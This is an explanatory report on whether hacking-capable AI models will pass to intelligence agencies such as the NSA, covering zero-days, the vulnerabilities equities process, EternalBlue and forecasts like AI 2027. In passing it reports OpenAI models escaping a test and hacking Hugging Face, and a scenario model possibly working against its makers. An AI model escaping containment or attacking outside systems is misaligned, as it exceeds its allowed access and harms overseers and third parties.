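# Will AI models that can hack come under the control of intelligence agencies?

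## Background: hacking by AI models, the agencies, and four degrees of control

Some AI models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them with little human help. Until recently this work required trained specialists, many of whom work for signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications, or for military cyber commands. Several forecasters have predicted that these agencies will regard the most capable models as weapons and take charge of them. Whether the forecasters are right depends on what the models can do, which part of a government responds, and what counts as taking charge.

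### How a model finds a flaw

Suppose a bicycle lock springs open when someone pushes a strip of plastic, cut to the right shape, into the keyhole. The weak spot in the lock is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. The plastic strip is an exploit, which *Information Security*, a set of lecture notes from Brooklyn College, defines as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer doesn't know about it. During that time, no corrected lock exists, and owners have no reason to distrust the one they have. Once the manufacturer learns of the flaw and sends out a new part (in software, a patch), the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but every unrepaired lock is still as easy to open. Computer hardware can have zero-days too, according to *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute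 of Standards and Technology (NIST), but most of the ones that matter here are in software.

A language model only produces text, so developers who want it to find software flaws connect it to a program that can open files, run software on an isolated machine and return the results to the model. The model and the program together are called an agent. The agent reads code and looks for places where the programmer may have made a false assumption, such as that nobody would enter a name ten thousand letters long. It then writes and runs a test of that guess. If the software handles the test correctly, the guess was wrong, and the agent revises it or looks elsewhere. If the software crashes or reveals data it should protect, the agent runs narrower tests until it finds the cause. It can repeat these steps without human help. The work suits a machine because most guesses can be tested quickly,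 and wrong ones use little more than computing time.

AI agents have been finding real software flaws since at least 2024. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, reviews their record. In the summer of 2024, an agent in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program. About a year later, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source code using commercial models then available, and Google reported roughly 20 from its own agent, Big Sleep. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of finding and exploiting flaws.

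Meserole concludes that the skill grew along a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. The figures do not quite support that. The only numerical forecast in the testimony is for SWE-bench Verified, which measures software engineering, not hacking. Researchers predicted in early 2025 that the top score would reach 87 percent a year later; the leading models then scored about 80, and Mythos scored 93. The counts of zero-days come from different teams searching different code, so they do not show a trend. Meserole also directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI developers, who have an interest in keeping lawmakers calm. Even so, the record shows that the skill was in public view well before the US government's measures of 2026, early enough for an agency that wanted to prepare to do so.

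Attackers and defenders do much the same work until they find a flaw, which makes it hard for a developer to remove a model's ability to attack without also removing its ability to defend. Meserole describes defensive agents as "friendly attackers" that find an organisation's weaknesses first and then help to write, test and deliver the patches. The work differs once a flaw is found, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works on one target, while a defender has to produce a patch that breaks nothing else and get it onto every machine. Many of those machines belong to water utilities, clinics and local governments with hardly any technical staff. Skilled attackers used to find such places not worth the effort, but Meserole expects that to change as attacks become easier.

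### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is a military intelligence agency within the Department of War, a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. The NSA describes itself as both a combat support agency and a member of the intelligence community. It collects signals intelligence for policymakers and commanders. It also protects the companies that supply the armed forces and national security systems, which are the government networks that carry classified and military information. These two tasks conflict when NSA staff find a zero-day in a product that both foreign ministries and American offices use. They can exploit the flaw quietly or have the maker fix it, but a fix would protect the foreign ministries too. If an AI model found hundreds of such flaws, the NSA would have to make this choice for each one.

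U.S. Cyber Command is a military command. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, ordered its creation in 2009, and it began with people and equipment from the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The command defends the Pentagon's networks, supports other commanders with network operations, including offensive ones, and defends the country against cyberattack. Congress gave it about $2.7 billion for fiscal year 2025. Its commander expects more missions in 2026 than in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

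The NSA and Cyber Command are both based at Fort Meade in Maryland, and the same person leads both, an arrangement that officials call the "dual hat". General Joshua Rudd now holds both posts. In the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he told a Senate committee that the dual hat allows decisions "at the speed of war". General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts until April 2025, said that a 2022 study favoured keeping the arrangement. But the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence had sponsored that study, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could order an outside one.

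Since June 2026, the NSA's director has been responsible for deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered" under a presidential order. Because of the dual hat, the director is also one of the likeliest users of those models, and commands forces that already use AI for "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control", as Rudd put it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and helps states, hospitals, banks and utilities defend themselves. CISA does not collect foreign intelligence, so it has no use of its own for an unpatched software flaw. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, by June 2026 the Trump administration had cut a third of CISA's workforce and pushed out almost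 every senior career official, and the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The NSA lost leaders in a purge in 2025 but largely escaped steep cuts.

The Department of Commerce, also civilian, administers export controls on sensitive technology and houses NIST, which develops technical standards. NIST runs the government's testing centre for AI, which the administration renamed in 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the post within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the models it tests.

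CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying an October report by the news site The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. All this suggests that intelligence agencies could gain control without a seizure. If CISA and CAISSI lack the people to judge a dangerous model, the work may shift to the NSA, which has them.

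An intelligence official already has a coordinating role over AI policy as a whole. On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment is weaker evidence for the forecasters than it looks. The task force's other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump's announcement was about coordinating federal work and reaching out to companies, consumers and religious organisations, but it did not mention holding models or approving their release.

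### Four degrees of control

A state's control over a model can be divided into four degrees: access, testing, restriction and custody.

Access means that an agency uses a model as a customer, as when an analyst has a commercial model summarise foreign documents. The company still trains the model, sells it to others, and can change or retire it. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

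Testing means an agency measures what a model can do, possibly before the public sees it. Commerce's centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may take part. A tester can therefore see more of a model's hacking ability than a customer does, but still have no say over what the developer does next. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 executive order that set up further testing, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

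Restriction begins when the state decides when a model is released or who may use it. The administration did this in 2026 when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this episode with the executive order's voluntary approach. A restriction binds the company but does not by itself transfer the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone with a copy run it.

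Custody means that the state holds the weights and decides every use of the model. If a company installs a copy on an agency's classified network but still sells the same model elsewhere, the agency has the weights but not custody. The clearest example of custody is an older tool, an exploit that an agency's own staff write, keep on the agency's machines and use without asking anyone outside government. A state would have custody of a commercial model if the company surrendered its own copies, or kept them and ran them only on the state's instructions. A state could also train its own model and never release it.

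Everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish these degrees. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August on the NSA's part in the government's voluntary testing programme, where "access" chiefly means the chance to test. Someone who read only the headline could think the NSA wanted to own the models or make a large software purchase.

The most common mistake is to confuse using a model with controlling it. A ministry that runs on Microsoft's software does not control Microsoft, and an agency that builds its work around a company's model may come to depend on the company, which can change or withdraw the model. A government also doesn't have to go through the four degrees in order. It can restrict a model it has never tested, or use one for years without restricting anything.

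The forecast that intelligence agencies will take over models that can hack combines two claims. The first is that a model's hacking skill moves the state up this scale, towards restriction and custody. The second is that an intelligence agency ends up holding the control. If the Commerce Department blocked a model because of its hacking skill, only the first claim would have come true, because a civilian department would be in charge. If the NSA used every model on the market but could not hold any of them back, neither claim would have come true.

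## The forecasts that hacking ability would bring the agencies in

The best-known forecasters of state control over AI expected the state to step in for several reasons, including the models' hacking ability, and most had the White House or the Pentagon in mind more than the NSA. They did not quite predict that an intelligence agency would take custody of a model because it could hack, so anyone testing that narrower forecast has to piece it together from their arguments.

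### What the forecasters predicted

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would not leave superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to a start-up. He expected officials in Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

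Aschenbrenner's precedent for such an abrupt change was the spring of 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. He also pointed out that the atomic bomb project began slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the government at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the full effort didn't start until December 1941. If officials can delay that long and still act, a long period of inaction is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, and nobody can refute it much before its deadline.

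Aschenbrenner gave hacking only half a sentence as a possible trigger. He wrote that the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or one "autonomously hacking critical systems, or something else entirely". He worried more about espionage, and thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies would be a major factor in the final decision.

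Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected a smoother arrangement. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or agree "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge in a joint venture with the state. He concedes in a footnote that this would be unusually private for such a powerful weapon, since contractors make parts of nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. Even so, a government chain of command would decide the military uses of the most powerful model, which comes close to custody.

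Hacking plays a much larger part in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The training that teaches OpenBrain's first agent to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying more of the company's services for cyber work, though procurement rules slow it down. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a new model, Agent-2, and they are most interested in its hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, say this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president only adds security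 requirements to the company's contract.

That is the passage closest to the forecast, and in it a model's hacking skill leads to a contract clause. Other events lead to tighter control. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and then military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team and its employees need security clearances. In August officials draw up plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to take data centres from weaker AI companies and give them to OpenBrain rather than to an agency. In October someone leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be working against its makers, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to run the company jointly. The officials are worried about the model's possible disloyalty, the company's power and the loss of jobs. They consider replacing the chief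 executive but back down when employees protest.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a prediction, not advice. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027* by then, so the forecast may have influenced some of the people whose behaviour it was meant to predict.

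Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, responded directly to Aschenbrenner. They expected the government to gain control through one policy after another as its worries grew, and to nationalise the companies only as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of such policies, including vetting a company's customers, limiting how it may deploy a model, controlling its key staff and buying its shares. They thought a single Manhattan Project was unlikely because AI had drawn more than $1 trillion of private funding, and because firms such as Google and Microsoft had built their long-term plans around their AI laboratories, which a government could not easily separate from the rest of the business.

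None of the three scenarios in *Soft Nationalization* starts with hacking. In one, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with enormous salaries. In another, China develops swarms of autonomous drones. In the third, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and the government takes over the whole company. The third resembles the hacking forecast because one dangerous skill in one company leads to a complete takeover. But the government in that scenario acts to stop the research and bans similar work elsewhere, whereas a signals-intelligence agency that took a hacking model would presumably want to use it.

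By mid-2026, hacking ability had become a leading trigger in these forecasts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four developments that could lead the US government to take much tighter control. The first is a model that crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. The others are a leap in capability that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Control would grow in stages, from mandatory reporting, to conditions on release, to secret development work for the state. In the article's most likely outcome, AI companies stay private but operate much like defence contractors, and the government reserves seizure for a crisis. The article was written with knowledge of how officials had reacted to Claude Mythos Preview, so it is weaker evidence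 of foresight than the texts of 2024 and 2025.

### Models that hack and models that spies want

An agency might step in to use a hacking model, to keep it from others, or because the company cannot protect the model's weights from foreign spies. Most of the detailed work behind these forecasts concerns the theft of weights.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, supplied the numbers for *AI 2027*. Dean measures skill by a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five people would take. Dean puts the horizon at ten minutes at the end of 2024, five hours at the end of 2026 and 400 hours by August 2027. Five people working 400 hours do 2,000 hours of work, so a model with that horizon could do in an eight-hour day the work of 250 top hackers.

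The figure of 250 is less reliable than it looks. Dean defines the number of hackers a model can replace by the tasks it completes 95 percent of the time, but calculates that number from the length of task at which the model fails half the time. The eightyfold rise in the first eight months of 2027 is based on Dean's assumption that hacking skill would keep pace with the speed at which AI accelerates AI research, not on hacking tests, so anyone who doubts that acceleration has no reason to accept the eightyfold figure.

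Dean rated AI companies' protection against theft on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level five could withstand a top-priority operation with about a thousand staff and a budget of up to $1 billion, run by one of the most capable states. Dean put start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level two in late 2024. That November, 21 of 27 people polled at an AI security workshop thought a state would probably steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach level five without both legal pressure and government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for a larger government role, and calls the leading laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

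These arguments imply that intelligence officers would come into a company to guard its model, which is not the same as having custody of it. But people who vet the staff and watch the servers already have much of what custody would require. The security specialists also doubted that the government would hurry. In a second, much smaller poll, Dean asked what would happen if officials learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on CyBench, the hacking test. The ten participants put the chance of an urgent effort to reach level five within six months at 33 percent.

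### The argument for custody

With its parts put in order, the argument that an agency will take a hacking model runs as follows:

1. A model becomes better than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. The intelligence agencies learn of it.
3. They judge that leaving the model with its company costs more than taking it.
4. The government has a legal instrument for taking it.
5. The state takes custody.

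A sequence like this is less likely than any single step in it. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence only about a 33% chance.

**A model surpasses the experts.** The model need not outdo the single best hacker, since thousands of copies can make up for a small gap in skill. The claim would be confirmed if a model found serious flaws in software that good teams had searched for years, and turned them into working exploits at lower cost. It would be wrong if models did well in contests but poorly against defended networks. Contest organisers choose problems they know have a solution, so Dean assumed that a model that solves 25-hour contest problems can solve only five-hour real ones.

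**The agencies learn of the hacking ability.** Companies have reasons to tell them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs officials because the executive branch is the only body that could stop the company and might find out anyway. Agency staff testing models before release would be good evidence for this step, while a company using a model internally for months without telling anyone would be evidence against it. In the scenario, OpenBrain has promised to show Britain's testing institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British know nothing about the models it keeps for internal use.

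**The agencies judge that taking the model would do less harm than leaving it with the company.** Most of the disagreement is about this step. If the company keeps the model, spies may steal it, the wrong customers may buy it, and the company may refuse to support some operations. If the state takes it, researchers may resign and investors may stop paying for the next model, which would soon leave the state with an obsolete one. Aschenbrenner thought it reckless to leave such power to "a random CEO". Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, likewise argue that the makers of a technology that finds thousands of exploitable flaws should not govern it by their own judgment alone. That is a good argument for public control, but a court, a regulator or Congress could exercise that control instead of the NSA. The forecast would look more likely if agency officials pressed for exclusive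 use of a model or opposed its sale to others, and less likely if they bought it on ordinary terms and welcomed its wider release.

**Whether the government already has the legal power it needs** depends on what it wants to do. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could use emergency economic powers and export controls, without a vote in Congress, to stop a company from moving model weights abroad, but that expropriation would need a vote. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen to release Mythos widely. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a power to keep weights in the country is not a general power to approve releases at home. Neither power would make the weights state property. The Defense Production Act may reach further,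 but when the Biden administration used it in 2023, it asked AI developers for test results and other information, not their models.

Officials can also press companies without using a law. When the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, its only leverage was the threat of a worse relationship, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A company might delay some sales to preserve that relationship, but it would have far more reason to fight a demand for its model's weights. If the government ordered a company to hand over the weights and the courts upheld the order, that would therefore confirm this step. A ruling against such an order would refute it, unless Congress then changed the law.

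**The last step is that the government takes custody of the model.** A government with the motive and the means may still settle for less, as the president does in *AI 2027* despite having a memo on full nationalisation. The clearest confirmation would be a formerly commercial model that now served only the state. The forecast would fail at this step if officials had the power to take a model and had said they wanted to control it, but left it on sale. Giving the weights to the Pentagon would fit the forecast better than giving them to the Commerce Department, because the NSA and Cyber Command are both part of the Pentagon.

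### Three rival forecasts

Many observers expect the agencies to be content with access and testing. An agency needs intelligence and successful operations, and it can get both without owning a model. As a customer, it can switch companies when a better model appears and leave investors to pay for the training. If it also tests models before release, few new capabilities will surprise it. Cheng and Katzke, replying to a reader of their post, say that a government wants control over uses that bear on national security, such as cybersecurity and weapons, and that ownership would add little except legal and political trouble. The Cairo Review describes the arrangement of June 2026 as "state access without formal state control".

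Those who expect custody reply that a company can refuse an agency that is only its customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over the company's ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review calls this "exactly the kind of dispute that makes nationalization plausible", and predicts that a military that depends on these models will demand guaranteed access and the right to override a company's limits. The risk of refusal is a good reason for an agency to seek guaranteed rights over one copy of a model, but an agency seeking custody must also want to deny the model to everyone else.

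Other forecasters doubt that denial can work, because similar models will spread too fast. In the spring of 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, estimated in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* that two or three American companies would have Mythos's abilities within about six weeks, and that China would follow, perhaps soon. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, experts predicted that open-weight models would be able to do the same within months, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If these forecasts are right, an agency would have to seize one model after another from several companies, and it could not seize the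 Chinese ones.

Aschenbrenner answered this in 2024 by predicting that training would become so expensive that only two or three developers could stay at the front, with open-weight models trailing them by a couple of years. He also argued that a lead of mere months could decide a war, so the spread of one model would be a reason to secure the next. The disagreement is about how long a lead lasts compared with how long it takes to put a model under state control. With a two-year lead, an agency could spend six months on legal work and secure buildings and still have a model that its rivals lacked, but if the lead were only three months, anyone could download a comparable model before the agency had finished.

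The remaining rival forecast rests on defenders' need for these models. Private companies own and run much of America's critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Like the thinly staffed public utilities, they need capable models to find holes in their systems before attackers do. An agency that kept the best model to itself would leave them exposed, and banks, software makers and much of Congress would probably oppose it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argued in autumn 2026 that defenders had a brief advantage and that governments should get advanced AI to them before attackers caught up. OpenAI sells such models and gains if governments agree, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives, because an agency cannot easily search private code it has never seen.

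Aschenbrenner would accept that defence comes first and have the government organise it, with civilian uses to follow once the danger had passed. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks compares Mythos to the atomic bomb and argues that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time. If so, distributing the models widely might help attackers before it protected hospitals. A supporter of custody could add that an agency might keep the model and share only the flaws it finds, so that software makers could fix them. The NSA would then have to disclose nearly every flaw rather than keep it for spying. A government that mainly feared attackers could also restrict sales to vetted defenders without taking custody of the weights.

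## How agencies hold hacking tools today

The forecasters expected an agency to treat a capable model much as it treats an exploit, by keeping it secret and deciding who may use it. American agencies have handled exploits that way for decades, but their control is incomplete. Private companies write many of the tools, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies can make the NSA disclose a flaw it would rather keep secret, and some of the best tools have ended up with America's adversaries.

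### Where exploits come from

The NSA employs researchers who take apart the products that foreign targets use, look for flaws and write exploits for them. Agencies also buy hacking tools from contractors. One of these is Trenchant, which develops such tools and is a subsidiary of the American defence company L3Harris, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). Brokers buy other exploits from independent hackers and resell them, often to governments.

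Ablon and Bogart studied this market for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). One firm told them it charged three to five times the prices on the public list of Zerodium, a well-known broker. They also found that the buyer often decides what an exploit is worth, regardless of how long it took to find. Buyers also pay for upkeep, because an ordinary software update can stop an exploit from working.

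An agency protects an exploit by classifying it, letting only cleared staff handle it and using it sparingly. Each use risks exposing the exploit, because the victim may record the attack and work out which flaw it depends on.

### Who may authorise an operation

American law classifies operations by their purpose, not by the tool used. If the NSA uses an exploit against a router in a foreign port to copy shipping records, it is collecting intelligence. It does this under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order, and under surveillance statutes that require court approval to target people inside the United States. The intelligence committees of Congress oversee the work.

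If Cyber Command uses the same exploit to wipe the router, that is a military operation, overseen by the secretary of defense and the armed services committees. In 2018 Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity. This exempts them from the rules for covert action, which require the president to sign a written finding before an agency secretly tries to influence events abroad. Lawyers call the military and intelligence rules Title 10 and Title 50, after the parts of the US Code that contain most of them.

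The two uses can conflict. If Cyber Command wipes the router, the port's engineers will investigate, and the NSA may lose access to the shipping records there and everywhere else the same router is in use. Because one officer leads both organizations, an arrangement called the "dual hat", that officer would have to settle the dispute. The law would classify operations by a model in the same way, based on what the operators did to the router, and it has no separate category for an exploit that a machine wrote.

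### The choice between keeping a flaw and disclosing it

The U.S. government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a zero-day secret or tell the maker so it can be fixed. ("Equities" are the interests that each agency has at stake.) The Washington Times (2017) reported that officials set up the process under President Obama but first explained it publicly in November 2017, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools. The charter they released, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

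The process starts when an agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. The agency sends a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one working day. Any agency with an interest then has five working days to accept or oppose the recommendation. If one objects, the agencies have seven more working days to settle the matter. If they can't, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly.

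The board's members come from the Departments of Defense, State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the director of national intelligence. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. CISA did not exist in 2017, but its parent department, Homeland Security, has a seat. The members seek consensus and vote if they don't reach it. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. When the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker about the flaw within seven working days where possible. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to review the decision every year until someone fixes the flaw or it becomes public.

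The members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether the maker would produce a patch that users would install. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or criminal investigations, and consider whether the agency could get the same result another way. They also consider how the government's relations with companies and allies would change if its use of the flaw became public. They can compromise by limiting how agencies use the flaw, for example, or by telling defenders how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

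The exemptions are broad. A poorly configured system doesn't count as a vulnerability, and agencies need not submit flaws they knew of before 16 February 2010. Agreements with partners and sensitive operations can also keep a flaw out of the normal process, in which case the agency reports it directly to the board's chair under rules in a classified annex. A flaw can also go unsubmitted when an agency buys a tool without its technical details. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino, California, attack. The FBI said it had not bought the rights to the technical details and so had nothing to submit.

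In December 2019, Congress required the director of national intelligence to report each year how many flaws agencies submit and disclose. The first public figure, released in 2025, was 39 flaws disclosed in 2023. The board had withheld ten of these in earlier years before deciding to disclose them. The public does not know how many flaws the board kept secret. China's 2021 rules, by contrast, require software makers to report flaws to the state. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found these rules unchanged after the launch of Mythos.

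A board that meets monthly would struggle to keep up with the flaws a good model can find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested AI models on the core of Windows, and one set of runs found 125 distinct zero-days, more than three times the number the government disclosed in all of 2023. If the NSA found flaws at that rate, the board would have to decide on them in batches or by general rules. The charter also covers only the flaws, so it doesn't require an agency to report that it has a system for finding them.

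### EternalBlue and Trenchant

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run code on another computer over a network without the user clicking on anything. Former officials said the NSA had used it for more than five years and collected a great deal of intelligence with it.

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. How the group got them is not publicly known. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The US government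 blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue, with other techniques, to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. In November Dark Reading (2017) linked the US government's new charter on disclosing software flaws to the demands for openness that followed the leak.

Critics of hoarding often cite EternalBlue, and the case partly supports them. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would still have had it in 2017. But the patch had been out for two months when WannaCry struck, and the victims had not installed it. The secret also got out because someone took the finished exploit, not because another researcher found the same flaw, so the attackers needed much less skill than the people who wrote it.

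Over three years, Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, stole eight exploit components that the company was supposed to sell only to the US government and select allies. Williams, an Australian, had previously worked for his country's signals-intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. He sold the components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to supply buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. His contracts with the broker included further payments for support. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, while prosecutors put his takings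 at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency.

Another set of tools may have come from the same company. In February 2025, Google's researchers saw a surveillance company's customer using Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. In July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by December it was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Nobody has shown that Williams sold it, and how it leaked remains unclear, according to Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit*.

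These cases weaken the argument that a state should take a hacking model because companies can't guard it. The NSA lost its own tools in 2016, and Williams was a former intelligence officer at an established contractor, the sort of person governments trust. An agency may still guard a model better than a start-up would, but its record with exploits doesn't prove it.

### Private firms under federal control

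The Trump administration has invited more companies to do this work. On 12 August 2026 the president signed a White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that creates a programme for private American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online.

Suppose a bank finds that a gang abroad is stealing from its customers. It can hire a company in the programme and share what it knows. The company then proposes an operation, such as breaking into the gang's servers to copy or destroy data. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review every proposal, and the company may not act until they approve it in writing. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. If the company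 finds that it has hit an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report the error. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The targets must not belong to a foreign government, but officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence connects it to a state. A company could therefore attack hackers who secretly work for Russia or China. According to Lawfare, foreign laws against hacking may also apply to a company's staff, even when the US government has approved the operation.

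The memorandum matters to the forecast because civilian law-enforcement departments run the programme. It is addressed to the NSA's director, among other officials, but in the public text the intelligence agencies' main role is to help keep operations from interfering with one another. A classified annex may give them a larger role. The public text also doesn't make clear who would own a zero-day that a company found while working for the programme, or whether the company would have to submit it to the equities process.

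It does not rule out operations by AI agents, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes. With federal approval, a company could therefore run a commercial model against a gang, and the government would control the operation without holding the model.

### How long a secret lasts

An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it soon. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of a stock of zero-days within a year, and *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure. If that rate stayed constant, an agency that started with 100 secret flaws would have about 94 still secret after one year and about 84 after three. At a hypothetical constant rate of 50 percent a year, it would have 50 after one year and 12 or 13 after three.

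The higher rate gives the equities board more reason to disclose flaws, because the agency gets less use out of each one and disclosure protects more people. At 5.7 percent, patching all 100 flaws would close about six that someone else would have found that year. At 50 percent, it would close 50 such flaws, some of which foreign spies or criminals would have found first.

RAND's figure comes from a small and possibly unusual collection of exploits, and it measures only how often flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of hoarding worry more about adversaries who find a flaw and keep it secret.

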